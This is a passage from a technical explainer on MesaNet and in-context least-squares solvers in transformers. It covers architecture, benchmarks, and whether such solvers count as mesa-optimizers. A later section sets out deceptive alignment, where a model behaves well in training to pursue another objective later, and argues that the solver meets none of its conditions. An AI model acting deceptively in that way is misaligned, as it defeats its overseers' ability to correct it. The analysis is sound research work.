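Unlike the synthetic sequences, text does not follow a linear rule, so it was not obvious that a layer that fits linear maps would help predict it. Von Oswald's group first tried this in their 2023 study on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained models with two and four layers. The first layer was always softmax attention, and the later layers were softmax attention, linear attention or mesa-layers. The models with mesa-layers predicted text better than those with linear attention and came close to those with softmax attention throughout. The group cautioned that these results do not show what standard transformers do.

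### Why the first version did not scale

The original mesa-layer has to run sequentially in training and becomes unstable when it forgets. Von Oswald and colleagues measured the effect of these limitations when they built MesaNet, a language model with a redesigned mesa-layer. At 400 million parameters, the original layer trained about ten times more slowly than the redesigned one, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points worse. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

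The gap of 3.2 points is large. The other recurrent models of this size, which read with a fixed amount of memory, differed by only about one point from best to worst. The group attributes the gap to the lack of forgetting. This is plausible, because they filled up short training sequences with unrelated documents. A layer that cannot forget fits one map to all the documents in a sequence, much as the model in the two-task experiment blended W₁ and W₂.

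### How MesaNet solves the problem in parallel

Each MesaNet head keeps two running matrices. One collects products of values and keys, and the other is the Gram matrix of the keys:

M(t) = γ(t) M(t−1) + β(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

G(t) = γ(t) G(t−1) + β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ

The forget gate γ(t) and the input gate β(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the head computes from the current token. A γ near 0 nearly erases the past, and a β near 0 keeps the new pair out. The head then solves

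(G(t) + Λ) x = q(t)

for x and outputs M(t) x. Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties and takes the place of I/λ in the original layer. The result is the least-squares prediction with older pairs weighted down. The penalty no longer shrinks as the head forgets, so the matrix stays safely invertible.

Before solving the least-squares problem, each head mixes the keys of the last four positions with learned weights, and does the same for the queries. Other modern recurrent layers do this too. In a mesa-layer it also helps with token binding, since the key at a position can contain the previous token while the value contains the current one. MesaNet therefore doesn't need a softmax layer to form these pairs.

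The solver is the conjugate gradient method, a classical iterative method for equations A x = q in which A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. If x starts at zero, the remaining error r starts at q, and so does the search direction p. Each step does the following:

1. It computes the step size α = rᵀr / pᵀA p.
2. It adds α p to x and subtracts α A p from r.
3. It sets the next direction to the new r plus a multiple of the old p. The multiple is the new value of rᵀr divided by the old one.

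We can check this on the two-pair example from the section on the mesa-layer, where A = [3, 1; 1, 2], the query is (1, 1) and the sum of values times keys is (5, 3). The first step gives x = (0.286, 0.286) and a prediction of 2.29. The second step gives x = (0.2, 0.4) and the exact prediction, 2.2.

MesaNet uses conjugate gradient, which, unlike Chebyshev iteration, calculates its coefficients from each problem. This requires divisions that a stack of linear attention layers cannot perform, so MesaNet's solver differs from the one that the group reconstructed in trained transformers.

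The expensive part of each step is the product A p. For position t it is

A p(t) = Λ p(t) + Σ w(t,i) k(i) [ k(i)ᵀ p(t) ], with the sum over all i ≤ t,

where w(t,i) is β(i) multiplied by all the forget gates after position i. The sum is gated linear attention with the keys also serving as values and p(t) as the query. The preconditioning construction multiplies by its matrix in the same way, using one layer per step.

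This lets MesaNet use existing fast software for linear attention, which divides a sequence into chunks and stores the running matrix only at the boundaries. For a position inside a chunk, the software applies the stored matrix, which covers all earlier chunks, to p(t) and adds the contributions from within the chunk using a masked matrix product. The solver can run its first step for all positions at once, then its second, and so on. For 2,048 tokens, 30 rounds of solver steps replace 2,048 consecutive updates of the inverse. The backward pass solves similar equations in the same way.

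The mesa-layer still requires considerable computation. The largest model has 28 blocks with 12 heads each, so a single sequence of 2,048 tokens requires about 690,000 solves. With k solver steps, a mesa-layer needs roughly k times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention. Even so, training speed was competitive with that of transformers and other recurrent models.

The group also had to protect the solver from long runs of the same blank token, which appeared in some of the training text, especially code. These runs add the same key to the Gram matrix G repeatedly. They kept every penalty above 0.25 and capped the forget gate at 0.9975 when the input gate is fully open. Since keys have length 1, the largest eigenvalue of G then cannot exceed 400. With a penalty of 0.25 in every direction, the condition number stays below about 1,600.

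### Results at one billion parameters

Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with a transformer and several recurrent models, including Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to DeltaNet. All the models had the same overall design and nearly the same number of parameters, and they read the same data in the same order. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The largest models had about one billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned text dataset, in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

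The group divided the reasoning benchmarks into "local" and "global" ones using a control transformer that can attend only to a short window of recent tokens. On the local benchmarks, the control often matched the full transformer with a window of only a few tokens, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about how models use context. On the global benchmarks, the control's scores rose as its window grew.

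| Measure | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity on six text collections (lower is better) | 13.79 | 13.87 | 13.79 |
| Global reasoning, % correct | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Local reasoning, % correct | 50.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| Recall of facts from the context, % correct | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples, % correct | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
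| Translation after 50 examples, BLEU score | 8.2 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

MesaNet matches the transformer in average perplexity and is slightly ahead of Gated DeltaNet. Most of the differences between the two recurrent models are small, and the researchers selected one training run per model by its perplexity, so the order could change with another run. MesaNet's lead in recall is larger, but it depends on the amount of training. With 15 billion tokens, Gated DeltaNet led MesaNet 39.3% to 38.6%. With 50 billion, MesaNet led, and the next-best recurrent model was plain DeltaNet, at 40.5%.

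Comparing MesaNet with two of the other models, Mamba2 and GLA, shows how much the solver contributes. In this study, Mamba2 is linear attention with a forget gate, and GLA adds an input gate. MesaNet has the same gates as GLA and adds the solver.

| Model | What it adds | Perplexity on SlimPajama | Recall, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | Forget gate | 11.39 | 37.7 |
| GLA | Input gate | 10.99 | 39.6 |
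| MesaNet | Least-squares solver | 10.83 | 41.8 |

The solver lowers perplexity by 0.16, less than half as much as the input gate does, but the two additions improve recall by about the same amount. At 400 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, the solver lowers perplexity by 0.25, a small gain given that the original layer was 3.2 points worse without forgetting. On text, perplexity evidently depends more on what a layer keeps in its least-squares problem than on how exactly the layer solves that problem.

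MesaNet trails the transformer in recall almost entirely because of two of the six tests, SWDE and FDA, which both require retrieving facts from documents. MesaNet scored 63% on SWDE and 33% on FDA, while the transformer scored 83% and 71%. On each of the other four tests, the two models scored within about two points of each other. In FDA, the answer usually appears at the very beginning of an input of about 2,000 tokens.

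Limited memory is the likely reason. After 2,048 tokens, a softmax head has stored 524,288 numbers, while a MesaNet head of the same width stores 32,768 at any length. A recurrent model has to compress the text into this fixed-size state before the question appears, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token when processing the question. Solving the least-squares problem exactly does not remove this limit.

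Average perplexity also doesn't show how the models differ between early and late positions. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the transformer up to about the 64th token. MesaNet kept its advantage past the 512th, but the transformer was better at later positions. The early advantage can't be due to the solver alone, because models without one have it too. Hawk, which has a simpler memory and the worst recall of all the models, was the strongest at the start of the sequence. A hybrid that alternates Hawk layers and mesa-layers had slightly lower perplexity than MesaNet.

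On texts of 4,096 tokens, longer than those in training, MesaNet's average perplexity across four collections was 11.7, compared with 60.5 for the transformer and 11.8 for Gated DeltaNet. But a transformer restricted to a window of 1,024 tokens also did well on long texts, so low perplexity on them doesn't show that a model uses distant information.

The group also tested small models on artificial languages whose grammar differs from sequence to sequence. These tests are closer to the synthetic tasks of the earlier sections, because the model has to infer each sequence's grammar from the context. MesaNet did better than the other recurrent models and about as well as transformers.

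### How many solver steps a head needs

The main results use 30 solver steps for every head at every position. In theory, an exact solution can require 128 steps when each key has 128 numbers, but early experiments showed little improvement after 30.

The solver can also stop when the remaining error falls below a chosen fraction of its initial size. With that fraction set to one in 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model used about nine steps on average and predicted as well as it did with a fixed 30. Cutting the number of steps equally for all heads harmed predictions more, especially late in the sequence.

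The heads' condition numbers explain this. In a 400-million-parameter model, one or two heads in nearly every layer had large condition numbers that grew along the sequence, while those of the other heads stayed low. The heads with large condition numbers hardly forget, so frequent key directions keep accumulating weight while rare ones gain little. A head that forgets quickly holds only a few recent key-value pairs, and the fixed penalty keeps its least-squares problem well conditioned.

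The same analysis compared each head's output with what gated linear attention would have produced from the same keys, values and query. The two outputs were usually closer in direction in the heads that needed the most solver steps. MesaNet rescales each head's output to a standard size, so only its direction affects later layers. The number of steps a head needs therefore does not measure how much the solver changes its output.

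These findings describe the problems the heads solve, but not what their keys and values represent. Under the hypothesis for the basic synthetic task, each key is the previous observation and its value is the observation that follows. MesaNet learns its keys and values without this constraint, and a head that links names to attributes would fit a least-squares map just as one that predicts the next token would.

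### Other ways to fit the context

The test-time regression framework treats all these layers as one family. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* summarizes the framework as defining each layer by how much weight it gives each key-value pair, what kind of function it fits, and how it solves the fitting problem. MesaNet, GLA and Gated DeltaNet all fit linear maps and differ mainly in how they solve the problem. Atlas, a related layer, fits only a sliding window of recent pairs and can use a small nonlinear network instead of a linear map.

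The paper proposes a compromise between DeltaNet and MesaNet that takes less compute than MesaNet. It keeps only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which is easy to update and invert because each coordinate can be handled separately, but this loses any information about correlations between coordinates. In a trained DeltaNet model, the main directions of the Gram matrix were fairly well aligned with the coordinate axes, which makes the approximation more reasonable.

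A layer can correct the query, as MesaNet does, or the key it uses to write a new pair, as recursive least squares does. The two methods give the same prediction with the full inverse, but can give different predictions with only the diagonal. In the two-pair example, correcting the query with the diagonal gives 3.17 instead of 2.2, which is still much better than linear attention's 8. Correcting the write key gives exactly 2.2, but only because the first key happens to lie along a coordinate axis. The researchers chose to correct the write key, which also worked better in their experiments.

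The version they trained makes a milder correction, because they limited each coordinate's multiplier to between 2/3 and 3/2 to keep training stable. The largest multiplier can therefore be at most 2.25 times the smallest, so layers with this restriction cannot come close to inverting a badly conditioned Gram matrix.

Adding the correction to Gated DeltaNet slowed training by about 10%, but the resulting model was still more than 20% faster than MesaNet. At one billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.4% on commonsense reasoning and from 33.9% to 35.0% on retrieval from the context. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, falling from 18.05 to 18.01. For Kimi Delta Attention, a related layer with a separate forget gate for each coordinate, retrieval accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 34.9%. These scores can't be compared directly with MesaNet's because the benchmarks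 and training settings differ.

*Preconditioned DeltaNet* describes MesaNet's solver as prone to numerical instability during training, but von Oswald and colleagues report few such problems after they bounded the penalties and gates. They also ran the solver at higher numerical precision than the rest of the model.

Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DELTANET-PC*, keep the exact solution but change the training method. They use predictive coding (the "PC" in the title), which updates each part of a network to reduce that part's own prediction errors, without sending errors back through the whole sequence. Training memory therefore doesn't grow with sequence length.

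Their layer changes its memory matrix by the Δ that minimizes the sum of three terms: the remaining error on the new pair, the disturbance to the values stored for earlier keys, and a penalty on the size of Δ. This Δ is the recursive least-squares update of the original mesa-layer.

Morrill and Zemel tested the layer on memorizing sequences and on recalling values from keys. It recalled sequences perfectly if they were no longer than the memory's dimension. With 512 items and a dimension of 256, recall deteriorated gradually. They claim no accuracy advantage over mainstream architectures, which they say solve such recall tasks easily.

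### From performance to mechanism

A built-in least-squares solver could help a language model regardless of what its ordinary layers compute, as with the hybrid model on the synthetic tasks. An improvement therefore wouldn't show that ordinary transformers probably contain such a solver. A transformer that already had a good one might even gain less from another.

The largest improvements also have a simpler explanation. A mesa-layer is a better associative memory than linear attention because it reduces interference between similar keys. This alone would improve recall, even if no transformer fitted a linear model to its context. Comparing MesaNet with Mamba2 and GLA shows what a solver adds to linear attention, but none of the three is a standard transformer.

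The comparison with the transformer is more relevant, but it does not suggest that the two work the same way. They have equal average perplexity, but MesaNet predicts better early in a text, while the transformer predicts better late and recalls far more. If softmax layers were only imperfect least-squares solvers, replacing them all with nearly exact ones should not lower recall by ten points. Transformers must therefore do something else as well, most likely direct retrieval. Some of their layers could still contain a solver, since the model of Daniels and colleagues combined retrieval with prediction from a fitted rule.

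The theory led researchers to the mesa-layer, but the layer's success on text is weak evidence about what transformers learn without it. That success would count for more as a prediction if nothing else had suggested the layer, but least squares is an obvious choice for anyone designing a memory. Garnelo and Czarnecki arrived at the same closed formula while looking for functions that attention cannot compute efficiently, and Morrill and Zemel derived the same update from predictive coding.

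Replacing layers in a trained language model would be a better test. Researchers could keep the rest of the model fixed, train a mesa-layer to imitate one of its softmax layers, and compare the loss with that of a linear attention layer with the same gates. If the mesa-layer did much better on new text, particularly where the Gram matrix is badly conditioned, that would suggest that the original layer corrects for the Gram matrix too. A retrieval layer would be needed as another control, because a mesa-layer with a weak penalty can return stored values almost exactly. The test could also miss a solver spread over several layers, as in the preconditioning construction, unless researchers replaced those layers together.

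## Is an in-context least-squares solver a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization" before these experiments, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on how trained AI systems might end up with goals their developers did not intend. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a model that fits this definition and was itself produced by optimization, which they call base optimization.

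Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Likewise, low prediction error doesn't make a transformer an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They also expected that deliberately producing a mesa-optimizer with 2019 technology would require an artificial setup designed for that purpose, and the synthetic tasks come close to that.

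### What the layers search through

According to the hypothesis, the model looks for a linear map Φ. But in the preconditioning construction, no layer ever holds a candidate map. The layers hold a vector x of ten numbers and move it toward A⁻¹ s(t). Each plain Richardson step is a gradient step on

½ xᵀ A x − xᵀ s(t),

which has the gradient A x − s(t). This function does not measure prediction error, because it doesn't depend on the successors of the past inputs. But the steps lead to the same prediction as gradient steps on the in-context objective, so a search through maps does take place, if only implicitly.

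The gradual algorithm suggested by the probes of the six-layer model fits the definition better. Its prediction slot holds a candidate output that improves from layer to layer. But the network can't score this candidate, because the observation it predicts hasn't arrived yet. At most, the layers compute how well the implied map fits earlier pairs.

Hubinger and colleagues use the word "search" more broadly than people who would reserve it for programs that compare many options, such as a chess engine. They count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these search through possible weights. One of their examples of a network that optimizes is Universal Planning Networks, which has gradient descent built into its computation. A definition that excluded the transformer's gradient steps would also exclude base optimization.

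The fixed number of steps is not a serious obstacle either, because six layers in a row can do the same arithmetic as a loop that runs six times. However, the loop could continue until the error is small, while the stack stops after its last layer. The single trained layer is the hardest case because it takes only one step from zero, computed as a sum of products multiplied by a constant. Few people would call that a search, but it's hard to say how many layers a search needs.

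The original mesa-layer uses a closed formula to compute the exact minimum without trying any candidates. Its recursion produces a series of maps, but each one is already the best for the pairs seen so far. Strictly speaking, the layer therefore does not search, although it minimizes the objective better than any stack of attention layers. MesaNet's conjugate gradient solver does search, and it reaches practically the same answer. This is consistent with a definition of mesa-optimizer based on internal structure, but it means that whether a system meets the definition reveals little about how well it optimizes.

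### Where the objective is

The layers compute the gradient of the in-context objective L, but the value of L need not appear anywhere in the activations. Each pair contributes its error multiplied by its input to the gradient. The pairs are in the activations and change with every sequence. The weights and the architecture determine the squared-error form, which the context cannot change.

Suppose three pairs each have input 1, and their targets are 0, 0 and 3. Without a penalty, the map with the smallest squared error is 1, the mean of the targets, and the map with the smallest absolute error is 0, the median. A least-squares solver adds up the errors and stops at 1, where the errors −1, −1 and 2 sum to 0. To minimize absolute error, it would have to add up only the signs of the errors, which a linear attention layer cannot compute. At 1 the signs are −1, −1 and +1, so the solver would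 keep moving toward 0.

Some alignment researchers have objected that the solver does not explicitly represent its objective. In their view, it is one fixed procedure that happens to agree with gradient descent on squared error, and it could not be redirected toward another loss. They argue that any program optimizes something if we drop the requirement that the objective can be changed. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps, which by that standard perfectly optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

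The objection is right about the form of the loss but goes too far. We can redirect the solver by giving it different pairs, as von Oswald and colleagues did with labelled examples. It can also handle a family of regression problems, while a bottle cap has no equivalent ability. Many standard numerical programs also minimize only squared error, and we still call them optimizers. The table compares the systems discussed so far.

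| System | Candidates it moves through | Where the objective is | Where the procedure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base optimization | Weights | In the training program | Programmers |
| Stack of trained attention layers | Estimates in the activations | Form in the weights and architecture, pairs in the activations | Base optimization |
| Original mesa-layer | None, since it uses a formula | Form in the layer's definition, pairs in the activations | Programmers |

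### The case for the name

The ordinary transformers learned their solver rather than having it programmed in, through base optimization that only reduced the error in predicting the next observation. The resulting procedure fits a new map to each sequence, even when the matrix that generated the sequence never occurred in training.

Next-token training also makes the term "mesa-optimizer" more appropriate. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the training task is optimization. The 2022 experiments by von Oswald's group were close to meta-optimization because they trained models directly on regression problems. In next-token training, the solver appears because it helps with a different but closely related task.

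The experiments also agree with a simple model that Hubinger and colleagues used to explain when mesa-optimization is worthwhile. Suppose training can apply a total amount P of optimization to N problems that each need a different solution. Building a model that can apply an amount x while it runs costs f(x) of the total. Each problem then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

When every sequence has a new W, N is practically unlimited, so the first term vanishes and only optimization at run time helps. When all sequences share one W, N is 1, and a solver is worth building only if x is larger than f(x). The signs of a solver did disappear in the control with a fixed W. But a retrieval method would also be much more useful when W varies, so this agreement is not specific to optimization.

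"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also predicts that limits on computing time will discourage mesa-optimization, which fits these solvers less well. It conjectures that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A seven-layer transformer has a strict limit on depth and still appears to run an iterative solver. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since training doesn't have to find the shallowest circuit, but a limit on depth evidently doesn't prevent this kind of algorithm.

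### Conditioning on observations

The main argument against the name comes from an older debate. Hubinger and colleagues described two studies as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. In one, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on varied environments. Because the network adapted to new environments without retraining, they concluded that it must contain its own learning procedure.

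Critics in a later online discussion thought this result should not have surprised anyone. A good strategy for such tasks has to keep track of past rewards and act on them, so successful training must produce a network that conditions on its observations. One critic was also willing to call this a learning algorithm, but pointed out that behavior alone can't show whether the network performs a search.

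The same argument applies to the basic task, where every good predictor has to infer W from the context. It is even stronger for least squares, which is also Bayesian inference if the noise and the entries of W are Gaussian. With noise of variance σ² and independent entries of mean zero and variance τ², the probability of a candidate Φ, given the sequence, is proportional to

exp( −Σ ‖s(i+1) − Φ s(i)‖² / 2σ² − ‖Φ‖² / 2τ² ).

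The most probable Φ is the one that minimizes L with λ = τ²/σ². Because this distribution is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean, and the mean gives the lowest expected squared error for the next observation. On such data, a perfectly trained model would make the same predictions as regularized least squares, whatever computation it used. We could then describe the model as minimizing L even if it contained no solver.

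In the 2024 version of their paper, von Oswald and colleagues write that the algorithm they identified is this kind of inference "under the correct Bayesian prior and likelihood function". They use this to argue that next-token training can produce models that infer the hidden state of the world instead of memorizing correlations. But in the basic task, the Gaussian prior isn't correct, because W is always orthogonal.

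The one-dimensional example, in which W is 1 or −1 and the sequence begins 2, −2, makes the difference visible. If the noise has variance 1, the correct Bayesian estimate of W is

tanh( Σ s(i+1) s(i) / σ² ) = tanh(−4) ≈ −0.999,

which predicts 1.999 for the next observation. Least squares with the matching λ of 1 predicts only 1.6. The ideal method squashes a sum of products and never divides by the Gram matrix.

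Saying that a model is "conditioning on observations" therefore doesn't specify which algorithm it uses. The deep transformers on the basic task showed no sign of exploiting W's orthogonality. This supports the least-squares account only modestly, because it is unclear how much a ten-dimensional model could have gained from using the orthogonality.

The Bayesian account explains which predictions are good, and the solver account explains how the layers compute them, so the two are compatible. Someone who accepts both can still find the word "optimizer" unhelpful, but that disagreement is more about vocabulary than about the transformer.

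### What the result means for misaligned goals

Safety concerns motivated the 2019 definition, and the solver is a poor example of them. It optimizes how well a map fits some vectors and does not compare the real-world consequences of different outputs, so running it for longer only improves the fit.

The most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training only to protect a different objective that it will pursue later. They give three conditions for it:

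- The model's objective must extend across updates to its weights.
- The model must represent the fact that training selects it for some base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
- The model must expect the threat of modification to end.

The reconstructed solver meets none of these conditions. The sequence defines the solver's objective, which disappears when the sequence ends. Nothing in the reconstruction represents the training process or its future. The experiments so far provide no direct evidence for deceptive or power-seeking models, but they should matter to anyone who doubted that a network could learn an optimization procedure.

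A milder concern about inner objectives does apply. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the in-context objective coincides with the base objective, applied to an implicit linear model. The two have the same form, but the base objective measures errors on observations the model has not yet seen, while the in-context objective measures how well one map fits pairs the model has already read. A good fit to past pairs is a proxy for good predictions, and it works in training because W stays fixed within each sequence.

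Labelled examples break this connection, because the false pairs pull the fit toward W/2. If always predicting zero has a squared error of 1, the fitted map has an error of 1/4 on targets and 5/4 on the unrelated inputs that follow them, averaging 3/4. A model that applied W after each input and predicted zero after each target would average 1/2. The solver still minimizes its own objective, since no single map fits the mixed pairs better.

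This is a harmless version of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, in which the inner objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. It requires no goals in the everyday sense. It also suggests a practical use for research on solvers, because if we know which pairs a model fits, we can predict how it will fail on unfamiliar data.

### A built-in solver with a learned objective

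The mesa-layer's designers supply the solver, so base optimization determines only the objective. Hubinger and colleagues had already considered such designs, which they called "hard-coded optimization", and suggested that a strong built-in optimizer might reduce the benefit of learning another one.

The hybrid model is consistent with this suggestion, since one mesa-layer replaced several softmax layers. But a network with mesa-layers could still learn further procedures across its layers, so this result does not establish that building in one optimizer keeps others from emerging.

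Hubinger and colleagues also hoped that hard-coding would let developers specify the inner objective or train it directly. The mesa-layer allows neither, because base optimization still selects the keys and values only for their effect on the final prediction. The layer thus removes uncertainty about the algorithm but not about what the learned objective represents, which is the question that matters for inner alignment.

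### From small models to language models

The claims about larger models are more cautious in the second version of the main paper than in the first. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers perform well because of an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization" and suggested that mesa-optimization might underlie in-context learning in large language models. Even then, they doubted that a single explanation would cover everything and declined to comment on the risks.

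The 2024 discussion calls the result "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs" and says more work is needed outside controlled experiments. It also gives a different explanation for why training finds the solver: partly that least squares suits these particular tasks, and partly that transformers can approximate it efficiently. This explanation is easier to defend than a general architectural bias, and it gives less reason to expect the same algorithm in a model trained on text.

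The best-known criticism of the extrapolation is *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post by Blaine, who runs the group AI Safety Tokyo. The post appeared by May 2023, at least four months before the next-token study, so it predates both versions. It examines the 2022 regression study by von Oswald's group and a paper from the same year in which Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models learn in context by gradient descent.

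The post accepts the result for a single linear attention layer but doubts that it extends to deeper softmax models. It criticizes Dai and colleagues much more harshly, for rewriting attention as a kind of gradient update without saying which function's gradient it was, and for comparing in-context learning with a form of fine-tuning that they had restricted to make the two more alike.

Their strongest evidence came from real GPT models, where the changes that in-context examples made to attention resembled fine-tuning updates more than they resembled random vectors. The post replies that random updates usually make a model worse, so any two changes that improve it may look alike. The attention patterns themselves had a similarity of at most 0.687, whereas identical linear models would score 1.

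Only some of these criticisms carry over to the next-token work:

- *The missing objective.* This one doesn't carry over, because von Oswald and colleagues write down the function L and compare the trained layers with its gradient.
- *Training on regression.* The post asked whether single layers would still resemble gradient steps without it. On linear sequences they do, but the data still favor regression.
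- *Linearity.* Later softmax experiments weaken this criticism without removing it, since the group replaced only one layer at a time.
- *Language models.* The post proposed searching GPT's weights for matrices that fit the construction. The next-token study didn't do this, so this criticism stands.

A reply to the post cited the tuned lens, a method that trains a linear decoder at each layer of a language model to read off the model's current prediction. The decoders improve with depth, which could mean that the model refines one prediction step by step. Blaine answered that we would expect this improvement in any deep network, because later layers compute more useful features. A single decoder that works at every layer would be better evidence of such refinement.

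The synthetic models could be tested this way too. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer, so the probes don't show whether the layers share one format. In the constructions, the estimate stays in the same slot throughout, so one decoder should work for every layer.

Forum writers have also disagreed about whether gradient descent can discover optimization algorithms at all. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues that such looping algorithms should be hard for gradient descent to find. Its writer first thought a paper on gradient descent in transformers refuted this, but reconsidered because the paper had found only a variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer models trained on special problems.

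The next-token study covers deeper models, which makes this defense less convincing. But a least-squares solver is unusually easy for training to reach because it can be built gradually. A linear attention layer already computes most of a gradient step, one step lowers the loss, and each further step lowers it again. A planning algorithm that is useless until all its parts are in place would be much harder to find, and the experiments provide little evidence about that case.

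To extend the claim to language models, researchers would first need a task whose answer comes from the context. A prompt that lists several capitals and then asks for Germany's is unsuitable because the answer is already stored in the model's weights, and the examples mainly identify the task. Researchers would then have to locate the stored inputs and targets, change one target in the activations, and compare the resulting change in the model's prediction with the change least squares would produce.

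The two-pair example from the section on the mesa-layer shows why this could be informative. With keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), λ = 1 and the query (0, 1), least squares gives the two values weights of −0.2 and 0.4. Raising the first value by 1 therefore lowers the prediction by 0.2, because least squares now attributes more of the second value to the first coordinate. Linear attention gives the first value no weight here, and a single softmax head that retrieves values would give it a positive weight. Several softmax heads can also produce negative weights, so the predicted effects would have to match over many pairs, especially where the Gram matrix is badly conditioned.

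Even a close match would show only that the model computes a least-squares prediction. To call it mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense, researchers would also need to find estimates that improve from layer to layer and show that disrupting an early estimate changes the later ones as it would in the solver. The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier trained small models on synthetic data or built the solver into the architecture. None of them ran this test on an ordinary language model.
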